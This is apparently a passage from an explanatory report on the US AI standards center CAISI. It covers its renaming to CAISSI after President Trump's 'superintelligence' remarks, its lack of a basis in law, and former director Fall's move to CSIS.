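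The center kept producing tests and guidance without a permanent director. Fall's departure seems to have hurt its technical work less than the July headlines suggested. The vacancy probably hurt the center more in disputes with other agencies, which it had already been losing.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

In the autumn, for reasons unrelated to Fall, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in three years.

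At a lunch with technology executives in late September, President Trump said that the government would officially call artificial intelligence "superintelligence", abbreviated SI, because "artificial" did not describe it accurately. "It's superior intelligence," he said, as quoted in IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, an opinion piece, refers to a September executive order behind the change.

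NIST followed quickly. Its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a new title but keeps its original publication date. The agency last changed the page on 30 September. The center's page gives no date for the new name. Anthropic's researchers still called the center CAISI on 29 September, so its name most likely changed on 30 September or soon afterward.

NIST's page for the center lists the same duties as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". Lutnick, by contrast, had used the June 2025 renaming to announce new priorities.

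The new vocabulary creates a practical problem for an office that writes standards. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The government now uses the word for everything it used to call AI, including programs far less capable than that. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate. A foreign engineer who reads a draft on "SI-driven uplift" could easily think it is about future machines rather than models people already use.

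Trump's other remarks at the lunch may matter more to the center than its name. Asked whether AI needed guardrails or regulation, he said there was a belief in "tremendous self-regulation", and he mentioned the Justice Department and the FBI as able to deal with wrongdoing. The center's voluntary agreements fit that view, but he did not express support for giving the center the power to require tests.

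### No basis in law

The change of name also shows that the center's legal position had improved little. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had been preparing a bill in January, was still calling in July for Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit within NIST, according to MeriTalk. The administration could not properly have renamed the center within days if Congress had established it by name, so Congress had probably not passed such a law by the autumn. None is known to have passed by early December.

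A law could have helped with several of the problems Fall faced in his three months as director. Congress could set the center's duties in law so that a new secretary or executive order could not easily move them elsewhere. It could require the center to publish its findings, except those that are secret, which would have made the reported instruction in June much harder to give. It could also grant the center hiring powers like those Fall had admired at ARPA-E.

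A statute would do less to reduce turnover among directors. An administration could still replace a director after four days or three months unless Congress also set a fixed term and limited the reasons for removal.

### Fall at CSIS

Fall's next known job was vice president in the Economic Security and Technology Department of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank where he had already held an advisory or board role. CSIS (2026) announced on 13 October that he had joined.

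The department includes the Wadhwani AI Center, a program on strategic technologies, and groups that study energy security, American innovation and Chinese business. Fall had dealt with most of these subjects in government.

The new job does not establish why Fall resigned. The two announcements were twelve weeks apart, so he could have left without an offer and found the job afterward. He could also have been discussing the position before July, since he already knew the organization.

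At a think tank, he is freer to discuss how the government should test AI, though he would still have to protect what companies told CAISI in confidence. It is unclear whether he has spoken publicly about the center since leaving.
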